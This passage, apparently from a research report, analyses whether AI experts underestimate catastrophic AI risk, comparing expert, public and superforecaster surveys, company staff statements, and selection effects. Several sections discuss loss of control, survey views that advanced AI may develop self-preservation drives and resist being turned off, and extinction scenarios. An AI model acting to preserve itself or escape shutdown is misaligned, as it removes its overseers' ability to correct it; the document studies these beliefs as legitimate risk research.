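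Confidence also varied between parts of NASA. Feynman praised the shuttle's software, which a separate group checked as a sceptical customer would. When that group found an error, the programmers took it very seriously and studied how it had arisen. The software staff were in no more danger than the booster staff, so the difference must have come from how they worked.

The Challenger case alone cannot show how often managers are more confident than engineers, or how often the more confident managers are wrong. People study it because it ended in disaster, and launches that worried engineers but went well don't get the same scrutiny. Feynman also interviewed engineers after the accident, when hindsight may have raised their estimates. The count of 2,900 rocket flights is less affected by hindsight, and it is the strongest reason to think that management was badly wrong. If engineers and managers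 at an AI company disagreed as widely about the risk of a catastrophe, they would have no such record to consult.

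## What AI experts estimate, compared with other groups

There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the risk, so most of the evidence about how AI experts see the danger comes from asking them. If they underestimate risk because they feel safe or in control, they should give lower estimates than outsiders, and staff at AI companies should give the lowest. Experts give lower estimates than outsiders on some questions and higher estimates on others.

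### Who answered the surveys

Researchers have run three large surveys by emailing people who had published AI papers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers people who had published the year before in one of six leading conferences and journals, each of whom was offered $50. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues took names from an online preprint repository, which company researchers also use, and paid participants nothing. They also summarise a third survey, by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), who took names from a database of journal articles.

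| Survey | Who answered | Date | Response rate | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2,778 authors from six AI venues | October 2023 | 15% | How probable various outcomes are, including human extinction |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | June and July 2024 | 7.6% | Whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and what worries them most |
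| Bao and colleagues | 2,352 AI scientists | Published in 2025 | About 8% | How large AI's risks and benefits are |

About 15% of the people invited to the 2023 survey replied, so the views of those who didn't could change any of the results. Of those who replied, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Among everyone invited, that share could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the people who didn't reply agreed, to about 91%, if all of them did.

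Neither extreme is likely. The researchers kept the invitation vague so that it would not attract people with strong views, and only about 10% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The researchers also looked up 369 people who answered and 589 who did not. The two groups differed most in where they worked, with industry staff only 61% as common among those who answered as among those who did not. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. Both surveys therefore provide the least information about the people Critch was most worried about, those who build AI systems for a company.

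### Researchers on the worst outcomes

In the 2023 survey, the researchers asked everyone to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Respondents also answered one of three questions that asked more directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Depending on the wording, the median was 5% or 10%, and between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

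About 68% of these respondents thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. A majority (55%) also said that people's concerns about future AI risks come to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

The estimates had fallen since the year before. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and the mean was 14%. Between the two surveys, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. So researchers expected such machines sooner but were less worried about them, perhaps because they had learned something reassuring from the systems released that year or had grown used to them. The 2023 survey covered more venues than the 2022 one, but respondents from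 the original venues held similar views to the rest.

Industry and academic respondents gave similar estimates. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% for both groups, and industry staff were slightly more hopeful about an extremely good one (12.75% against 10%). This is the most direct comparison available between people inside and outside companies, and it doesn't support the idea that company staff see less danger. But "industry" here includes anyone at a company who publishes papers, and many of them may never have worked on the most advanced systems. Estimates varied more by where respondents had taken their first degree. On the extinction questions, the median was 10% for those who had studied in Asia and 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America.

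People who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median estimate of 9% for the chance of extinction, compared with 5% for people who had thought little about it. The paper also reports a much larger difference on the question about overall impact, with 71% of those who had thought a lot giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the others. But elsewhere it gives a median of 5% for both groups on that question, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%, so the extinction figures are safer to cite.

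### Researchers and the public

Researchers and the public seem to differ most when asked about AI as a whole. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public.

Part of this gap comes from people who took neither position, about 15% of the public and 4% of the researchers. Among those who did take a position, the figures are 91% for researchers and 67% for the public, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. The researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample only from Britain, though British researchers did not differ much from other researchers.

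Researchers and the public seem to differ mostly about AI's benefits. Among the British public, 36% did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. When choosing from a list of harms, both groups had the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers may therefore see about as much danger as the public does but much more benefit.

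Asking people whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks doesn't measure how large they think the risks are. Someone who gives AI a 70% chance of curing diseases and making everyone richer, a 25% chance of changing little and a 5% chance of killing everyone could well say that the benefits outweigh the risks. That 5% is also the median estimate in the 2023 survey.

Bao and colleagues sorted people by how large they thought AI's risks and benefits were. Among the scientists, 40.9% were "ambivalent", seeing both as high, compared with 21.2% of the public. Scientists were also more often simply positive (20.6% against 4.4%) and less often sceptical (9.5% against 25.3%). The largest group of scientists therefore saw high risks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts are complacent.

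O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% of the researchers named existential risk, while about 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. The coders counted related worries separately, including alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and disempowerment (1%). Because one answer could count in several categories, at most about 10% of the researchers named existential risk or one of these three worries.

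The 97% of researchers who did not name extinction may not all consider it a negligible risk. A researcher who is sure that AI will spread misinformation and gives extinction a 5% chance might well name misinformation. People name the danger most on their minds, which is more likely to be one they can already see.

O'Donovan and colleagues also object to the 2023 survey, which was run by an organisation focused on existential risk. They argue that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They are right that someone who has never considered the question will still give a number if asked for one. But nobody can check whether people underestimate a probability without asking them for it, so an open question cannot replace the numerical one.

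Researchers at companies were more likely than university researchers to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also slightly more likely to name jobs as their main worry (9% versus 7%), which would be surprising if they felt unaffected by AI.

The Pew survey fits the personal-safety explanation better. In it, 76% of experts were hopeful about AI's effect on themselves and 56% about its effect on the country, compared with 24% and 17% of American adults in general. The gap between the two groups was therefore wider on personal effects (52 points) than on national ones (39 points). But people who understand AI are likely to earn more from it, so the experts' confidence about themselves may be accurate. O'Donovan and colleagues note that both groups in the survey still wanted more regulation.

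The public seems far more worried than researchers about AI causing human extinction. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% of whom thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in September on a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of this.

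These polls are hard to compare with a median of 5%, because nobody knows what probability a respondent means by "somewhat likely" or "moderate". A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance might well call that a moderate risk. The public polls also came two or three years after the 2023 survey, and the September poll came after a week of widely reported warnings from people in the industry.

Different survey dates also make it harder to compare how fast people want AI to develop. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In the 2023 survey, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% chose faster progress. The researchers may have been less worried than the public, or concern about AI may have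 been lower in 2023.

### Forecasts of particular events

The best comparisons ask several groups to forecast the same clearly defined event by the same date. The Forecasting Research Institute does this regularly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), so their median is not the view of AI developers alone. *Thousands of AI Authors* summarises an earlier comparison, from a 2022 forecasting tournament by Karger and colleagues. The table gives each group's median.

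| Event | AI experts | Superforecasters | Another group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 (asked in May and June 2026) | 62% | 70% | 35% (general public) |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 (asked in 2022) | 3% | 0.38% | 2% (nuclear and biological risk experts) |

The 2026 result, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), goes against the simple explanation that experts underestimate risk because they feel personally safe. Nearly everyone could expect to escape an event that killed 50 people, so it would be easy to think "not me". Yet the experts thought such an event far more likely than the public did, and they may have had a better idea of how it could happen. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, either of which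 could cause $100 billion in damage without killing anybody.

The public's 35% is also hard to reconcile with the YouGov poll. Extinction would kill more than 50 people, so if most of the public thought extinction was more likely than not, their median estimate for an event killing more than 50 people should be above 50%. The YouGov question had no deadline, and the two samples differed, which may explain some of the conflict. But many people who call extinction "somewhat likely" probably mean a chance well below one half, in which case the public is less alarmed than the poll suggests.

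Superforecasters gave the highest estimate for the smaller event and by far the lowest for extinction. This may be because they start from how often similar events have happened, and accidents that kill 50 people are common while human extinction has no precedent. The AI experts' estimate for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Neither group can feel safer than the other from a hazard that kills everyone. If confidence in their field's ability to control AI were lowering the AI experts' estimates, those estimates would probably be lower than the ones from superforecasters, who have no such control.

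The tournament's sample of AI experts was small, however, with only 59 experts in AI, nuclear and biological risk combined, compared with 88 superforecasters. The 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median ran from 0.49% to 10%, and the superforecasters' from 0.10% to 0.75%, so they overlap slightly. People who join a tournament about human extinction may also be unusually interested in the subject, which would tend to raise the experts' median. Even so, the AI experts' 3% is in the same range as the 5% from the much larger 2023 survey, and a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers had a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome.

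People who agree about how dangerous a given level of AI would be can still give very different risk estimates if they expect AI to improve at different speeds. The institute asked the LEAP panel how likely it is that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Suppose two experts accept both figures, but one gives the faster scenario a 10% chance and the other gives it 50%. The first should put the overall risk at 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%, and the second at 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%.

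Another group of experts gave higher figures for the near future. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 AI experts from various countries rated 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of them, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% if things carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

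If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The LEAP experts gave their event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did, a 50% chance of happening by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance by 2035. The Delphi risks overlap heavily (for example, a cyberattack could also count under dangerous capabilities), which probably explains much of the difference. People may also overestimate each risk when they rate risks one at a time.

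The Delphi experts thought AI users and the general public were most vulnerable to these risks, and that developers and governments were most responsible for dealing with them. So they expected the harm to fall mainly on other people, yet still gave high probabilities. Some might have given even higher estimates if they had felt more exposed.

### People inside the companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the automation of AI research if necessary. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

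Like the earlier statement on extinction risk, it gives no probability. People also sign for different reasons. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that it would help to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Even someone who thinks disaster unlikely could sign for that reason.

Some employees went further in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Common Dreams reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed. Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low but put the chance that AI kills everyone within the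 next decade above 10%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a figure of at least 10% and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

Others gave still higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, writes that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

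Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, Williams's covers three and depends on a condition, and Irving's has no end date, so they can't be meaningfully averaged. But each is above the 5% median from the 2023 survey. All three people expect to die with everyone else if they are right, so they hardly seem to feel invulnerable. They are counterexamples to any claim that being a developer keeps someone from seeing serious danger.

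Public statements can't show what the typical developer thinks, because nobody knows how many colleagues with lower estimates kept quiet. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 900 put the risk of extinction at 1% and 100 put it at 15%. If 10% of the more worried group speak publicly but only 0.5% of the others do, because reassuring views rarely make the news, the public will hear from about ten worried researchers and four or five of the others. About two-thirds of the public statements would then give a figure of 15%, although nine out of ten researchers think the risk is 1%.

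The Harvard audience's median estimate was ten times that of the researchers in the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

Signatures have the same weakness. Nobody can tell whether an employee who didn't sign disagreed, feared for their job or never saw the statement. Many of the individuals who gave figures were safety researchers, who may have chosen that work because they were worried.

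The selection can also work in the other direction. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording in the press but express fear in private. If so, company leaders' public statements understate their fears. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that "many researchers" believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Both were describing colleagues, and the people who confide in a worried researcher may not be typical either. An anonymous survey of a random sample of each company's staff would settle the question, but none of the surveys described here used one.

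### Which groups give lower estimates

AI researchers give lower estimates than the public mainly when the question is broad or the outcome is extreme. They are much more hopeful about AI's effects, both overall and on themselves. They also seem to think extinction is less likely, though the public has mostly answered that question in words rather than numbers. For a specific event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, the public gave a lower estimate than researchers did. Superforecasters gave the lowest estimate of extinction. Researchers in industry and academia gave about the same estimate of the worst outcome.

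A general feeling of safety among experts would not produce this pattern by itself, because it should also lower their estimates of the smaller event. Even if experts had given a lower estimate than the public, that would not have shown that feeling safe affected their judgment. If the public puts the risk of extinction at 20% and researchers put it at 5%, the researchers may be too optimistic, but they would be too pessimistic if the superforecasters' lower estimate were right.

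Vague answers tend toward the middle of the scale, so the public could overestimate a rare event more than experts do even if neither group is biased. This cannot explain the LEAP result. If the experts' 62% were correct, vague answers would move toward 50%, but the public's median was 35%. The public probably differed from the experts in what they knew or imagined about how AI could cause harm, and that difference could also affect estimates of extinction.

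As with experts in other fields, part of the gap may also come from the researchers' demographics, since 81% of O'Donovan and colleagues' sample were men. Comparing the researchers with members of the public of the same sex, age and education would remove that part, but it wouldn't show whether the rest came from knowledge of AI, pride in the work or a feeling of being safe.

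## Whether beliefs about control and one's own case show up in AI surveys

If AI experts give low risk estimates because they trust their field to control the technology, the experts who trust it most should be the least worried. If they see themselves as exceptions to the risk, they should expect AI to take over other people's work before their own. Existing surveys allow a rough check of both predictions, although none measured how safe respondents felt.

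### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Severin Field asked AI experts directly about control in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. They rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn AIs off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also wanted AI that outperforms the best human scientists to arrive sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The table gives the average rating in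 each group.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Share of all who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 35% |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 37% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 17% |

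Respondents who trusted the off switch therefore tended to be less concerned, as the hypothesis predicts. But industry respondents trusted it slightly less than academics did, and were slightly more likely to call the risks overstated. If trust in the switch were what kept developers' estimates low, the industry respondents should have trusted it most.

Neither difference means much, because the industry group was so small. The published percentages are consistent with 86 respondents, including 57 academics, 14 people in industry and 8 safety researchers. If four of the 14 industry respondents had each answered one step lower on whether the risks are overstated, their average would have matched the academics'. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is far larger, but Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship, and people who think the risks are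 overstated rarely go into safety research.

Field's own explanation is that many respondents don't know the relevant concepts. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. It is the tendency of agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goal is. Someone who knows the idea has a specific reason to doubt that we could always turn an AI off. Among respondents who knew "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

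Part of that gap probably comes from the safety researchers. Their average rating of 1.29 is possible only if seven of them answered and their ratings added up to 9, so none of them can have agreed with the statement. If about 20 respondents knew scalable oversight, including all seven safety researchers, and three of the 20 agreed, then 23% of the other 13 would have agreed, compared with 15% of all 20. Familiarity also explained little overall. For instrumental convergence, its correlation with calling the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

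Field also ran a small experiment that could have shown whether ignorance was the cause. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Respondents were slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. With about 20 people per text and a few minutes' reading, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

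A strong correlation between believing that AIs can always be turned off and dismissing the risk would not show that researchers underestimate risk because they feel personally safe. If AIs really can always be turned off, a low estimate of the risk is correct. People may also start from a low estimate and believe AIs can be turned off because that fits it. And the statement is about what "we" can do, so agreeing with it shows confidence in humanity or in the field, not a sense of personal safety.

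### What happens when a question mentions loss of control

The 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* comes closer to an experiment on control. Each of its three questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment went to a random group of respondents. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wordings and averages.

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
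|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. But random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so the people who got the narrower question should have given lower answers. If researchers believed that 60% of the danger came from loss of control and the rest from causes such as deliberate misuse, the mean for the control question should have been about 9.7% (0.6 × 16.2%), half the actual mean.

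The doubled median makes the effect look bigger than it is. Many people answer exactly 5% or 10%, so a small shift in answers can double the median. When 47% of a group answer 10% or more, the median is below 10%, and when 51% do, it is 10%. If the two wordings had the same effect, a four-point gap in that share between groups of this size would arise by chance about one time in eleven. The case for incoherence is somewhat stronger than that, because the control question should have drawn lower answers, not equal ones.

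The control question's wording may have reminded respondents of a danger they had neglected. If so, their answers to the general question are too low because they had taken control for granted. This would be the best survey evidence so far that confidence in control lowers researchers' risk estimates. But the wording may only have made one scenario vivid, and people tend to find a scenario likelier once they can picture it. The answers to the control question would then be too high, and the answers to the general question could be sound.

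Some respondents may also have misread the question, since it is easy to take "human inability to control" AI as given and estimate only whether extinction would follow. Someone who sees a 20% chance of losing control, and a 50% chance of extinction if control is lost, should answer 10% but would answer 50% on this misreading.

A fourth version that named some other cause, such as terrorists using AI, would help separate these explanations. If it raised the answers as much as the control wording did, the increase would not be specific to control. The hundred-year version was narrower than the general question and drew lower answers, which is logically consistent.

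### When researchers forecast the end of their own job

The same survey asked 774 respondents when four occupations would become fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do the job better and more cheaply than people. The four were truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, as in the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire for the previous round. Respondents expected their own job, AI researcher, to become fully automatable last.

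Respondents then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Computing and mathematics was the most common category, with 91 answers, followed by the life, physical and social sciences (77) and health care (56). Respondents had just been asked about AI researchers, which may have brought computing to mind. They also skipped the question about AI researchers more than any other. Nearly 10% of those who saw one version of it left it blank, compared with about 4% for the average question.

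People who make an exception for themselves, expecting AI to replace drivers and shop assistants but feeling secure in their own jobs, would give these answers. If researchers underestimate how soon AI can do AI research, they may also underestimate how fast AI will improve afterwards.

The job may be harder to automate, though. Research involves choosing problems that nobody has solved, and there is less data to learn it from than for driving. Everyone may also see the difficulties of their own work and miss those of other people's. A researcher who has never operated on anyone may think of surgery as careful cutting, while a surgeon thinks of the patient who starts to bleed unexpectedly. That would be an error about one's own case, but it would come from knowing the work better, not from feeling safe.

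The forecasts also changed between 2022 and 2023. Among respondents who gave a date for each level of probability, the expected date for automating AI researchers moved about 22 years closer. The date for surgeons moved about six years closer and the date for salespeople three or four, while the date for truck drivers didn't change. If researchers were treating their own jobs as an exception, they gave up much of that belief in the year ChatGPT came out. If they were mainly protecting a comfortable belief, they would probably have changed their minds about truck drivers first.

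The dates are not very reliable. Respondents asked about tasks instead of occupations expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, earlier than the forecast for AI researchers, even though "every task" includes the tasks that make up AI research. The order of the four jobs is more reliable, because the same people rated all four in the same format.

People in other professions would have to rate the same jobs to show whether the order arises because respondents make an exception for themselves. The figures below are invented and give the years until each job is fully automatable.

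| Who makes the forecast | AI researcher | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 40 | 30 |
| Surgeons | 25 | 45 |

Here each profession gives its own job 15 more years than outsiders do, so both treat their own work as an exception. If AI research were just harder to automate, the surgeons would also have expected it to be automated later than surgery. To find out whether the gap comes from inside knowledge or a sense of safety, a researcher could also survey people who have retired from each profession. They know the work as well as their former colleagues but no longer have a job to lose.

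Nobody seems to have compared how AI researchers judge their own case with how they judge other people's. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) comes close in another profession. It asked German tax firms how far AI could automate four occupations, from tax clerks to tax advisors and auditors, and then showed some of them outside experts' ratings. If tax advisors' estimates were further below the experts' for their own job than for their clerks', they would be exempting themselves. The experts could be wrong too. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), workers may misjudge the automation of their jobs because they fear losing them or know little about AI, while experts may be too optimistic about AI's progress.

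Pew Research Center asked AI experts and the public about the same list of jobs. About half or more of each group expected AI to reduce the number of software engineers over the next 20 years. The groups disagreed most about truck drivers, with 62% of experts and 33% of the public expecting fewer of them. The software engineering result is some evidence against experts making an exception for themselves, because that job is the closest on the list to their own. But an expert could expect fewer software engineers and still think that others will lose their jobs first.

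### Company researchers and academics

Researchers at the leading AI companies may be less inclined than academics to think their own work is exempt from automation. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, four had previously worked at such a company, and nine were academics. Most of the current company researchers saw a fairly clear path from today's systems to ones that automate AI research, while the academics more often saw major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change a field.

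So the people building the systems were more willing to predict their own replacement, the opposite of what the hypothesis implies. This may also help explain the 2023 forecasts, since most of that survey's respondents were academics.

The interviewees offered several explanations for the split, and hardly any involved feeling safe. One company researcher attributed it to watching sceptical predictions fail year after year. Others said that believers leave universities to join the companies, and that companies have investors to impress. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where anyone who talks about AI improving itself risks looking like a crackpot.

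People can also expect to be replaced without expecting to suffer for it. An employee with valuable company shares could expect AI to do their job within three years and still feel secure. The loss of human relevance or employment came up in only six of the 25 interviews, in one of which a professor said, "You become irrelevant." None of the 14 main interview questions was about how automation would affect the interviewee personally.

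Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That is not an estimate for the whole field, because Field and colleagues found some of the 182 people they invited by searching for papers on AI that improves itself, and reached others through personal contacts.

Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Events since then have mostly fitted that distinction. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind report that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen.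 One achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and the other 2%. AI has therefore taken over much of the execution faster than the 2023 forecasts implied, but so far it has done less well at the part of the job researchers thought hardest. This is evidence that their forecasts reflected real difficulty, though they may also have been making an exception for themselves.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

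The most direct test would ask AI professionals how likely AI is to harm them and to harm other people. The closest to this is a Pew survey in which 76% of experts expected to benefit personally from AI, while 56% expected it to have a positive effect on the country.

Most of that gap comes from the answer options. On the personal question, experts could choose benefit, harm or "not sure". The national question also let them answer that the effects would be equally positive and negative, and 23% did. On each question, 15% chose the negative answer. Among experts who took a side, 84% were positive about themselves (76 of 91 percentage points) and 79% about the country (56 of 71), so they were hardly more hopeful about themselves than about the country. Among members of the public who took a side, the figures were 36% and 33%.

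Pew also found that 20% of experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years, compared with 35% of the public. Pew did not ask respondents how likely they themselves were to suffer major harm, so the survey cannot show whether experts think they would escape it. Pew could still check whether experts who expected to benefit personally were more likely to think major harm unlikely.

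*What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of workers in general, measured the threat people saw to their own jobs separately from the threat they saw to society, averaging four questions for the first and five for the second. In Denmark and especially in India, people who actively used AI at work saw more threat to their own jobs than others did (by 0.28 standard deviations) but less threat to society (by 0.17). Because the two beliefs moved in opposite directions, these people were not inferring everyone's safety from their own.

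No published survey seems to have put such paired questions to people who build AI. A study that did so would need a random sample of staff at the leading companies, including those who train, test and sell models, as well as academics in the same subfields and members of the public, all questioned in the same month. Timing and sampling matter. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of experts in Pew's survey two years earlier. The public's share was 10%, compared with Pew's 17%.

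A survey should ask respondents for the probability that each hazard happens within ten years, and then the probability that it harms them, a typical colleague and a typical adult in their country. The hazards should range from job loss, through a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, to extinction. For extinction, all the answers ought to be nearly the same. The survey should also ask how much the respondent, their company and the whole industry could each do to prevent the harm.

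If respondents who think they are unusually safe from job loss also give lower probabilities of extinction than colleagues who expect AI to advance just as fast, feeling safe may be affecting their estimates. The study could also include the order test, in which a random half of respondents answer the personal questions first. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between the halves, the study would need about 250 people in each. At Field's response rate, that means 5,000 invitations, and at least some of the companies would have to let their staff answer anonymously.

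## Telling feeling safe apart from other causes of low estimates

Suppose such a survey found that developers give lower estimates of extinction risk than other people who know as much about AI. Feeling safe would be one possible cause. People who already thought the risk was low may also have been more likely to become developers. Developers may be avoiding a frightening thought, or not saying what they believe. Their estimates may also be right. Researchers can attribute the difference to feeling safe only after looking for signs of these other causes.

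### Who takes the job

AI companies may attract people who already think AI poses little danger, just as chemical companies may attract toxicologists who think chemicals pose little danger. This selection can make a company's average risk estimate low even if nobody there is biased.

Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Many people study the question, and each makes an honest estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low. Because a probability cannot fall below zero, the errors are easier to describe in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9, so its log-odds are ln(1/9) = −2.197. If the estimates are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of them lie between 4% and 23%.

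Now suppose that everyone who puts the risk below 10% joins a company that builds the technology, and everyone else stays away. In a normal distribution, the people below the middle are on average 0.798 standard deviations below it. The joiners' average log-odds are therefore −2.197 − 0.798 = −2.995, which converts to 1/(1 + e^2.995), or about 4.8%. That is about half the true risk, although the original estimates were unbiased. By the same calculation, the people who stayed away average about 20%. If some of them become safety researchers, their estimates in a survey will be about four times as high as the builders', and each side could easily accuse the other of bias.

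Real selection is looser because people also choose jobs for the pay, the colleagues or the interest of the work, and some join AI companies because they are worried and want to make the systems safer. If people with estimates below 10% were three times as likely to join as the rest, the joiners' average estimate would be about 6.9%. Seabury, Reville and colleagues (2005) note in *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* that people who tolerate more risk may be more willing to take dangerous jobs. A company that attracts such people gets staff who accept a 10% risk without believing it is lower.

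Selection has more effect when people disagree more. If the standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the joiners' average estimate in the strict version of the example is about 2.2%. Estimates of extinction risk from AI vary widely, so even weak selection could matter. The 2023 survey of AI researchers found the same median, 5%, in industry and academia, which gives no sign that people with low estimates are more likely to work in companies. The survey can't rule out selection into AI research as a whole, which would lower both groups' estimates.

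To separate selection from perceived invulnerability, researchers could survey people when they apply for their first job at an AI company and again two years later, including those who turn down an offer. If the people who join already have lower risk estimates, and those estimates then stay the same, selection is the better explanation. The researchers would also have to track people who leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with grave fears about AI, and each such departure lowers the average risk estimate among those who remain, even if none of them has changed their mind.

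### When the most confident laboratory decides

Selection is stronger when a single organisation can act without the others' agreement. Suppose five laboratories independently estimate the risk in the same example, with the same spread. The lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations below the mean, which here gives log-odds of about −3.36, or a risk of about 3.4%. If one laboratory can introduce the technology alone, the decision depends on that lowest estimate.

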